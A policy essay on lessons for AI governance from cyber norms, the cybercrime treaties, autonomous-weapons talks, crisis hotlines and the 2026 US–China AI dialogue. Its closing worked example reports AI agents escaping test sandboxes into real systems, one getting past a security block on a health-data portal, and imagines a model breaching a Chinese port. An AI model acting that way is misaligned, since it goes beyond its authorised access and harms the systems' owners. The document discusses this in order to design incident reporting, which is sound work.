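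Devanny and Hurel address different questions, and both are largely right. Devanny's evidence shows that the norms have not stopped the conduct they describe, though it can't show how much worse things would have been without them. Hurel's evidence shows that governments find the norms useful for making accusations, which is a real achievement, though a smaller one than restraint. The talks cost little compared with a national cyber command, and they didn't prevent anyone from working in smaller groups. The stronger criticism is that small foreign ministries have only a few people for the subject, and those people have spent many weeks in New York arguing about agendas and appointments.

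### Designing talks on AI

The founding text for any AI forum should settle who appoints the leaders of its working groups, who chooses the groups' topics, and how their conclusions reach the decision-making body. These procedural questions seem the least important at the start but deserve the most care, because negotiators left all three unclear in 2025 and their successors spent much of 2026 arguing about them. Settling everything in advance may be impossible. Gafoor tried to close such gaps, but the chair's power of appointment was still dropped from the text. If negotiators can settle only one of these points, it should be the power of appointment, because a chair who can fill the posts can at least get the work started.

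AI negotiators should also let a small group write the first draft and tell everyone else from the start when they will join the talks. The group would need the few governments with leading AI developers on their territory, and some without any that would still suffer from an accident. The cyber talks took six years to move from the experts' norms to a report that all states had negotiated. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so the open stage should follow within a year.

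Finally, diplomats drafting a first set of AI norms should expect it to last at least ten years without additions. They therefore have reason to write about conduct, such as warning other governments after a serious loss of control, and to keep figures such as computing thresholds in an annex that technical experts can revise without a new consensus. They also have reason to keep the hardest legal questions out of the main text. The 2021 experts let each government publish its own view of the law separately. A similar document on AI could record when states think they may act against a dangerous system abroad, without delaying the rest of the agreement.

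## Choosing between voluntary rules and a treaty

The UN's 11 norms are promises, but a treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it. Usually nobody can force a state to comply with a treaty, so the difference matters mainly inside governments. A government normally signs a treaty first, to show that it intends to join, and is bound once it later ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament. Many states have to change their own laws before they ratify. Afterwards, a minister who wants to break the treaty must overcome objections from the government's lawyers and perhaps a challenge in the country's courts. A treaty can also create procedures that courts recognise, such as a way for police in one country to obtain evidence from another.

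Treaties are slow to make and change. Ratification can take longer than drafting, some signatories never ratify, and changing the text means repeating both stages. Governments also tend to insist on weaker wording when it will bind them. Despite these drawbacks, states have twice chosen to make a treaty on computer crime.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Its members wrote the text with a few other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Parties must make acts such as breaking into computers and computer fraud crimes under their own law. They must also give their police the power to secure electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests from abroad.

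For example, a detective in Ghana may need the records of an email account on a Canadian server. A company might delete those records within weeks, long before a formal request for legal help reaches the right office. Under the convention, Ghana can ask Canada to have the records preserved at once, then go through the slower process of obtaining them.

The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, six more than Rice and Lindsey Curtet gave in 2025. The Council had invited another 13 states to join. Foreign aid contributed to this growth. According to GAO, the State Department's law enforcement bureau helps fund a Council of Europe programme, begun in 2014, that trains developing countries and helps them align their laws with the convention so that they can ask to join.

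The convention has also had some influence on national law, though it's hard to say how much. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* gives the Council's own figures. By the end of 2025, 54 per cent of states had specific powers for electronic evidence broadly in place, while many others still relied on general rules about searching premises and seizing property. These figures count laws, so they are weak evidence of how often police use them or whether crime has fallen.

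Updating the treaty has been much harder than adding members. In May 2022 the Council of Europe opened a protocol, or add-on treaty, for signature to speed up the disclosure of electronic evidence. The 52 states that had signed it by December 2025 already belonged to the convention and broadly agreed on its purpose, but only two had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force.

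Russia was the only Council of Europe member that never signed the convention. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, Alexander Seger, who used to run the convention's committee, believed Russian officials had misread one article as a threat to their country's sovereignty. That article lets investigators open data stored abroad if someone with the authority to disclose it agrees. Russia then wrote its own convention.

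### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia presented its draft treaty in July 2016 at a forum for heads of security services in St Petersburg, and gave the UN a version the following year. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start drafting a treaty. Most Western governments opposed this but then took part to limit the damage. Russia wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism and discrediting the authorities, but the text the Assembly adopted in December 2024 mostly covers hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children online.

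The drafting committee had to try for consensus, but if that failed, it could adopt a provision by a two-thirds vote. In the final session, Iran forced votes on removing human rights safeguards and lost. Iran could have blocked the whole text under the rules of the UN's cyber security talks, which require consensus.

The convention obliges parties to help each other seize the proceeds of crime and to collect and share electronic evidence of serious crimes. Meduza notes that parties must be able to intercept a particular user's traffic when another country requests it, but need not store everyone's communications.

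Rights groups object most to the treaty's definition of a serious crime, which covers any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government whose laws punish criticism that severely could ask another state for its critics' messages. Defenders of the treaty reply that a state may refuse a request it believes is a form of political persecution, and that the Budapest Convention contains similar powers and a similar ground for refusal. That reply is fair for democracies, but the right to refuse does not protect a critic whom both governments want to punish, although two such governments could cooperate without a treaty.

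Russia's early proposals also alarmed large technology companies (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). They feared secret demands for customers' data and criminal charges against security researchers who probe systems to report flaws. The convention lets a state limit the offence of illegal access to people with dishonest intent. Azerbaijan has done so, but other parties need not.

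Supporters say the treaty benefits poorer countries. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, says many signatories see an opportunity for more cooperation and help building their capacity. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, argue that Indonesia must ratify the treaty before criminal syndicates outpace the law.

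Seventy-two states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp counted 96 by 4 December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and India signed between June and September 2026. The United States has not signed, although its diplomats worked to influence the text.

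The treaty needs 40 ratifications and has only three. The network had expected it to get there fairly quickly. Even Russia had not ratified it in August, when Meduza reported that the government would send it to parliament by the end of the year with reservations, which are statements that a state does not accept particular provisions.

The three ratifications show how much of a binding treaty a state can opt out of. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also declined the articles on child abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Vietnam will use the convention for extradition only with states that do the same.

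In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how outside groups may take part in the UN Cybercrime Convention's future conference (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). They will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Russia's draft protocol covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, and adds a catch-all offence for other harmful acts.

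The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof that a gap exists first. Britain proposes asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements also fail to cover the problem. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention is technology-neutral, so using AI to commit fraud doesn't make it a new kind of crime. Their argument is persuasive for fraud and hacking. It is also a reason to expect proposals to control speech in any treaty talks on "harmful AI".

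| Treaty | Opened for signature | Latest count | Needed to enter into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | 82 parties (June 2026) | In force since 2004 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention | May 2022 | 52 signatures, 2 ratifications (December 2025) | 5 ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | October 2025 | 96 signatures, 3 ratifications (December 2026) | 40 ratifications |
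| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | 21 signatures, 1 ratification (October 2026) | 5 ratifications, including 3 Council of Europe members |

### The dispute over binding rules for states

Neither cybercrime treaty was written to restrain governments' own hackers. Russia wants a separate convention for that. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association also known by its Russian initials NAMIB, argues that the Global Mechanism's most important task is to move towards binding obligations. It says these could help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software and hardware.

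The best evidence for a treaty is that states often ignore the voluntary rules, as even Meyer, who supports them, concedes. Supporters of a treaty can also argue that current law is unclear, because many operations fall short of the "armed attack" or "armed conflict" that existing rules address.

The United States and its allies answer that the UN Charter and the laws of war already bind every state, and that a new treaty could imply these rules don't apply to a state until it ratifies the treaty. They also fear that governments would use a treaty to justify censorship, and they doubt that anyone could verify limits on cyber weapons, because nobody can count them.

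Nobody can verify compliance with the voluntary norms either, but an unverified treaty could put the governments that obey it at a disadvantage. A government with independent courts and a critical press would probably have to obey a binding ban, while a more secretive rival could sign it and carry on as before. The Soviet Union did this when it joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

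Opponents of a treaty have the better case for now, although existing law is less adequate than they claim. States that can't agree on when a cyber operation justifies self-defence would have the same argument when drafting a treaty, with more at stake. Meyer favours a middle course, in which states would review each other's compliance with the norms, much as the UN Human Rights Council reviews each country's record. This would put some pressure on states to comply without requiring ratification, but it would depend on governments reporting honestly.

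### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. These talks are a test of whether states can agree more easily on binding rules for military technology when they have more time and a narrower subject.

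After eight years, the talks had produced very little. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked any move towards binding measures at that year's review conference. In 2023 states gave an expert group until the next review conference to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will complained that the carefully hedged mandate created an illusion of progress.

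The experts did make progress on the text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and that autumn 156 backed a UN resolution that looked ahead to negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, considered the draft a sufficient basis for binding rules, though it still wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

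At the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left its legal force undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that others might view it less favorably.

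Negotiators can start drafting before governments decide whether the text will be legally binding, and sceptical governments may find that they can accept the text. But a government will accept firm wording in a voluntary declaration that it would reject in a treaty, so negotiators who don't know which they are writing will probably draft cautiously.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the consensus forum, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed the conduct of many countries, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on advanced AI would achieve much less, because without the United States and China it would leave out most of the leading developers.

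### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

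The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, among them the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. It needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from Council of Europe members because the EU is not a member.

Its exemptions matter more for AI safety than the delay does. The treaty leaves out national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exemptions as a usual result of having to satisfy many nations.

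Each party can also choose how to deal with companies. Norway says it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The EU's declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. A developer that lost control of a model during training, before releasing it, could therefore fall outside the treaty. This gap is understandable in a treaty about human rights, but it means a ministry shouldn't count the treaty as protection against severe risks.

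### What made the cybercrime treaties possible

The cybercrime treaties restrain private criminals, so no government had to give up a capability it valued. Most states already punished fraud and break-ins and only needed to bring their definitions closer together. A country that joins also benefits quickly, even if some important states stay outside, because its police can ask every other party for evidence. The treaties need no inspectors, because a party learns whether another is cooperating from how it responds to requests.

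Procedure also helped, because a fairly small group drafted the Budapest text before admitting others, and the UN committee could vote. But the subject probably mattered more. A two-thirds vote seems very unlikely to persuade Russia or the United States to accept limits on its own cyber forces. The autonomous weapons talks also suggest that states resist limits on their armed forces. States have sometimes accepted such limits, as in the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, which provides for inspections of factories and stockpiles.

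AI risks resemble cybercrime to very different degrees:

| Risk | Who must change their behaviour | Likeness to cybercrime | Promising legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI for fraud or hacking | Private criminals | Very close | Existing cybercrime treaties |
| Criminals steal an unreleased model | Private criminals, and developers with weak security | Close | Existing treaties, plus national security standards |
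| A terrorist group uses AI to help make a biological weapon | Private groups, and developers whose models could help them | Fairly close | National criminal law and shared rules for developers |
| A developer loses control of a model | Developers and the governments that supervise them | Partial | Shared national rules first, then a treaty among key states |
| Armed forces use AI recklessly | Governments | Slight | Voluntary rules and talks between rivals |

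The UN Security Council can also set rules without a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, from private groups. The order was binding at once and needed no ratifications, but any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. A similar order on AI would need both American and Chinese consent.

### Binding limits on advanced AI

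Loss of control is the hardest case and the one where a new agreement would add most. Such an agreement passes Britain's test for new treaty obligations, since neither the cybercrime treaties nor the Council of Europe's convention requires anyone to supervise the training of a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty under which developers that train models above a set amount of compute would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was too high. Stricter proposals would ban the largest training runs.

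Like the cybercrime treaties, the proposal has the advantage that governments would carry it out through national law, by regulating companies on their own territory. But the incentives are much less favourable. A country that joins the Budapest Convention gets help with its investigations, while one that slows its own developers gains little unless its rivals do the same. Each government would therefore need a way to check that the others were complying. Large data centres are easier to count than cyber weapons, but an auditor would also need to see what happens inside them, which companies and intelligence agencies will resist.

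Time is an even bigger problem. The UN adopted its cybercrime treaty five years after deciding to draft one. At the same pace, an AI treaty started in January 2027 would be ready for signature around 2032, and ratification would come after that. The Council of Europe wrote its AI convention in roughly two years, but the treaty still wasn't in force two years after it opened for signature.

Negotiators would also have to decide which states must ratify before the limits apply. If ratification by any five states is enough, the treaty may bind only countries without large AI developers. If the treaty instead names the states that have them, any one of those states can keep it from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not ratified it.

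A ministry could reasonably start with something less ambitious than a treaty but more exact than a norm. The few governments with leading developers could agree on a short list of legal duties, such as testing before large training runs continue and reporting any serious loss of control, and each could put the list into national law. They would learn what the rules cost and whether the tests work. If a treaty followed, it would mainly have to give governments the right to check on each other, and parliaments would be ratifying duties that their companies already had.

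## Setting up channels for warnings and crises

Governments can open a warning channel without a treaty, but they have to agree on who will contact whom, about what, and how quickly the other side should reply. A channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it won't settle a dispute.

The best-known channel links Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct line, which opened that August. The line, known as the "red telephone", was an encrypted telegraph, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese television report. Writing suits a crisis better than speech because it gives translators time to work and both sides an exact record.

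In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during Israel's war with Moscow's Arab allies. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. The Soviets might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. After an accident with advanced AI, a government might similarly need to tell another that an alarming event wasn't an attack.

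### The parts of a working channel

A channel needs named contacts, preferably an office staffed day and night, because a single official won't always be available. Most cyber contact lists include two kinds of contact. A technical contact can compare logs and block an intruder, but only a diplomat or senior official can state on a government's behalf that an intrusion was unintended.

The two sides also need a threshold for using the channel. Every large country suffers intrusions constantly, so a low threshold would bury important warnings under routine reports, while a high one would delay warnings until the incident is already in the news. A threshold based on damage works badly for AI because nobody knows the damage in the first hours. A better threshold would be any unauthorised action by a model on a system in the other country, even one that seems to have done no harm.

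An agreed message format saves time by listing what the sender must report, such as when the event began, which systems it has affected and whether it is still going on. If both sides have translated the format in advance, they won't have to argue about the meaning of "agent" or "containment" during an emergency.

A duty to answer is harder to secure. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A written duty might not have changed that. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have promised to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours when another member asks. Ukraine asked Russia in February 2022, shortly before the invasion, and got no answer. The deadline was still useful because it showed other governments that Russia was refusing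 to explain itself and had not missed the request.

Regular tests keep the channel usable. The simplest test is a message that asks the recipient to confirm receipt, which finds addresses that no longer work and officials who have left their posts. Only an exercise can show whether the person who replies is able to reach a minister at three in the morning.

### How states have used the cyber channels

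In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin announced three links for cyber incidents, suited to different levels of urgency. The two countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled arms control notices since the 1980s and were staffed around the clock, would also carry messages about cyber incidents. This second link cost little because the staff and equipment already existed. For the most serious cases, a secure telephone line connected the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

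On 31 October 2016, the United States used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia about interference in the American presidential election. The message reached the right people quickly and in an unmistakable form, but Russia went on denying responsibility. The link's designers had mainly wanted to prevent misunderstandings. The Americans believed the operation was deliberate, so they had no misunderstanding to clear up and could use the link only to make a threat.

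Politics also interrupted the wider contacts. The working group meant to support the links stopped meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. American and Russian experts began talking about ransomware in 2021, but Russian officials said in April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, that Washington had closed that channel.

The OSCE's 57 members, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 11 voluntary confidence-building measures on cyber security in December 2013 and five more in 2016. Under one, each member names a contact point, updates the details every year and reports any change within 30 days. Another encourages consultations when an incident could cause political or military tension. The contact network, which is checked regularly, is the OSCE's most practical achievement on cyber security, though there is no well-known case of it calming a crisis between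 rivals.

The UN's directory extended the idea to every member state. Governments agreed on its design in the second Open-Ended Working Group in 2023, and it opened in May 2024. Each government may name diplomatic and technical contacts, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, maintains the list and sends regular test messages. More than 100 of the 193 member states had joined by the end of 2024. The directory probably matters most to small states, which may have no other way to find the right official in a country where they have only a small embassy or none. Participating governments are not obliged to reply when contacted.

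| Channel | Start | Who is on the line | Use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow direct line | 1963 | Leaders and their staffs | Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| US–Russia cyber links | 2013 | Response teams, nuclear risk centres, senior security officials | American warning about election interference, October 2016 |
| OSCE contact network | 2013 | National contact points | None well known |
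| UN directory | 2024 | Diplomatic and technical contacts | None well known |
| US–China AI incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Not announced | None announced |

States have several reasons not to use cyber channels. A government behind a deliberate intrusion gains nothing by answering honestly. The victim may not want to reveal how much it knows, because that could expose its sources, and it usually calls its allies before it calls the suspect. Response teams that trust each other also exchange warnings privately, without diplomats.

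Most of these reasons are weaker for an AI accident. The government of the country where the accident began wants the other side to believe its account, so it has a motive to call first and offer evidence. A channel for AI accidents could therefore be more useful than the cyber channels have been, if that government learns of the accident in time.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to September 2026

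President Biden and President Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Better preparation could have fixed the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials, but it would not have settled the dispute over restrictions.

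The leaders reached a narrower understanding in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The understanding included no means of verification and no point of contact if a problem arose. Both countries probably gave up little, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Still, both leaders explicitly accepted one specific limit on AI.

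The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two sides agreed to start talks between their governments. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that this was an agreement in principle.

The first exchange took place that September in New York, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, at a briefing mostly about tariffs and new councils for trade and investment. Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).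 Bessent said the two sides planned an emergency line and hoped to agree on what the main risks were. He gave the example of an AI agent that escapes control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths and not treat each other as a threat, and Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. The summit ended the next day with no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank.

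On 26 September each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same channel. It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, but Chinese statements kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter much more in a warning than in a press release, because a Chinese duty officer might take "super intelligence" to mean something far more powerful than the model that caused the incident.

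ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This military channel could easily overlap with the AI channel. CCTV News cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer found the error when rechecking the intelligence just before the operation. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, American officials would have had to decide which channel to use. A rule to always use the military channel first when armed forces are involved, and to copy the message to the AI channel, would remove that doubt.

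### What happened in November 2026

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. When a reporter asked in October about the date and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the reporter to "the competent department" without naming it (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

The status of the incident channel was no clearer. Rudd understood by early October that it was already running. But in a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Rudd and Bessent could both be right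 if officials had exchanged telephone numbers but settled nothing else.

In his speech, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance this work.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi wanted closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump listed super intelligence among the fields for cooperation. The two agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account mentions neither a separate round of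 the dialogue nor the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two ways. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.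 The Chinese account refers only to human control in general, so it doesn't show which version Xi accepted, if either.

Neither government's account of Shenzhen describes an exchange of testing methods, a threshold for alerts or a list of contacts. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a panel for 23 November on how the countries were taking the dialogue and channel forward. A commentary published on 24 November still described the working-level talks only as due that month. They may have happened quietly or slipped. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials a deadline for the missing details.

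### A narrow exchange or a wider bargain

Kelly and colleagues think the United States and China need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A narrow exchange on safety could build one. For example, testers would compare ways to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or to keep an agent inside its test network. The same people would meet several times a year, so a duty officer who received a warning would know whom to ask if it was plausible.

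Such an exchange has risks. A test for whether a model can help design a weapon contains clues about how to design one, and a government could use its rival's tests to make its own models look safer than they are. The two sides would do better to start with containment and loss of control, where a more careful rival makes everyone safer, and leave tests for weapons knowledge until later.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that incident notices only help after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He is right about the limits of a hotline. But an alert channel requires almost nothing of companies until there is an accident, while duties before release would be regulation, which Trump criticised in Shenzhen. Comparing tests may be the closest the two governments can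 get to such duties for now.

A wider bargain would link AI safety to other disputes, above all the American controls on advanced chips. This could give both sides more to gain, since China wants the chips and the United States wants reassurance about Chinese models, but the two countries have been moving away from such a deal. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent defended the restrictions afterwards and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

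A bargain would also make warnings conditional, though both countries should want to send them anyway. If China agreed to report accidents in return for chips, it would have a reason to stop reporting whenever Washington tightened chip controls. American officials would be similarly tempted to hold back a warning during a tariff dispute.

However, keeping the subject narrow doesn't protect talks from politics. China cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It's safest to assume that China will suspend the AI dialogue at some point too, so the agreement on the incident channel should include a promise to keep the line open even when the dialogue stops. That promise might not hold, but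 it would be much easier to obtain while relations are calm.

### Whether finance officials should lead

The trade mechanism did help start the talks. Bessent and He had the leaders' confidence and a reason to keep meeting, whereas the earlier channel had produced only one meeting, in Geneva. They could also quickly agree on a limited step without waiting for a new forum. The chip controls announced on 16 November did not stop the leaders from discussing AI three days later, so linking the two subjects has not wrecked the talks so far.

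If the tariff truce lapses and the trade teams stop meeting, the AI dialogue will lose its regular venue. At the September summit, the leaders extended the truce by only two months. A finance minister is also a poor first contact for a technical emergency. He Lifeng and Bessent have other work, and neither runs a duty desk where somebody can examine a model's logs at night. The foreign ministry's answer in October suggested that it didn't know the date of the next round, so an embassy may not know where to send a warning either.

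The two governments could keep Bessent and He as political sponsors and have offices with duty officers and technical staff run the line. These offices would handle ordinary cases and call the sponsors only when a message needed a political decision. The foreign ministries would receive a copy of every warning, because ambassadors would have to answer questions about it within hours. A smaller country can do the same by having the minister with the best access open the talks, then giving the daily work to officials who will still be in their posts after the next reshuffle.

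### A worked example

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but an error had left the models connected to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

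In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-data portal. CCTV News reports that the agent was collecting medical data when it met a security block and got around it. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, about three months later.

Suppose the same kind of accident happens between the United States and China. An American developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a network that should be sealed, but a wrong setting connects the network to the internet. The model breaks into a port operator in Ningbo and copies shipping records.

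The port operator might notice the intrusion first. Its security staff would see a skilled intruder working from an American network address and report it to China's national response team. An American intelligence operation is the obvious explanation, because ports matter in a war. The response team might ask its American counterpart, perhaps through the UN directory. But if the developer hasn't noticed or reported the accident, the American team will truthfully say it knows nothing, and Beijing may take this as a routine denial.

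The other possibility is that the developer notices first. Its staff stop the model, save the logs and call the company's lawyers. They then have to decide whether to tell the government, tell the port operator, or wait until they are sure what happened. If they contact only the port operator, Chinese officials will hear about the accident indirectly and may doubt it. If they contact only Washington, the speed of the warning depends on how quickly a US official finds the right Chinese office.

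For the channel to work, the developer should tell an American duty desk within hours, and the desk should alert its Chinese counterpart before the investigation is complete. AI safety institute staff could check the developer's account in the meantime. The first message might contain the following:

| Part of the message | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI model under test left its test network and entered a port operator's systems in Ningbo |
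| Time | When the intrusion began and when the developer stopped it |
| Technical traces | The network addresses the model used and the files it is known to have touched |
| Effect | Copied shipping records; no known interference with cranes or safety equipment |
| Status | The model is offline; staff are checking whether it left anything behind |
| Repair | The flaw the model used and how to close it |
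| Request | Preserve the port's logs and send questions to the named technical contact |

The sender could leave out the model's design, its other test results and the details of its safeguards. The port doesn't need these to recover, and they might help a rival developer. The entry on repair is harder to write, because if the flaw is in software that thousands of companies use, disclosing it lets China protect the port but also gives Chinese intelligence a way into everyone who hasn't yet fixed it. American agencies might also prefer to keep the flaw secret so they can use it themselves. It is usually best to tell the port and the software's maker at the same time, and to include temporary steps that block the intrusion while the maker prepares a fix.

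Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since "it was an AI test" would be a convenient excuse for a spy. The strongest evidence would be a match between the developer's logs and the port's, so the American side should offer its relevant log entries before seeing the Chinese ones. Returning or deleting the copied records under some form of outside check would also help. None of this could rule out that someone had arranged the accident, and the explanation would become less believable if such accidents kept happening at sensitive sites.

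The public terms of the channel between the United States and China leave most of these steps open. They refer to serious incidents but don't specify whether an intrusion with no lasting damage would count, which offices would handle warnings at either end, or how soon the recipient must answer. They also don't specify whether a developer must report to its government or what the recipient may do with the information. China could use a warning to fix the port's systems, then cite it as an admission of fault in a lawsuit or a sanctions decision. An American developer that expected this would be slow to report anything, so the two sides need to at least promise to use first warnings only for protection and repair.

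The two governments could test these rules with the Ningbo case before a real accident. A half-day exercise would show whether the duty desks could reach each other and whether the translated form made sense. They should then reverse the roles, with a Chinese model in an American hospital, because each government will probably find flaws in the rules faster when it receives the warning.

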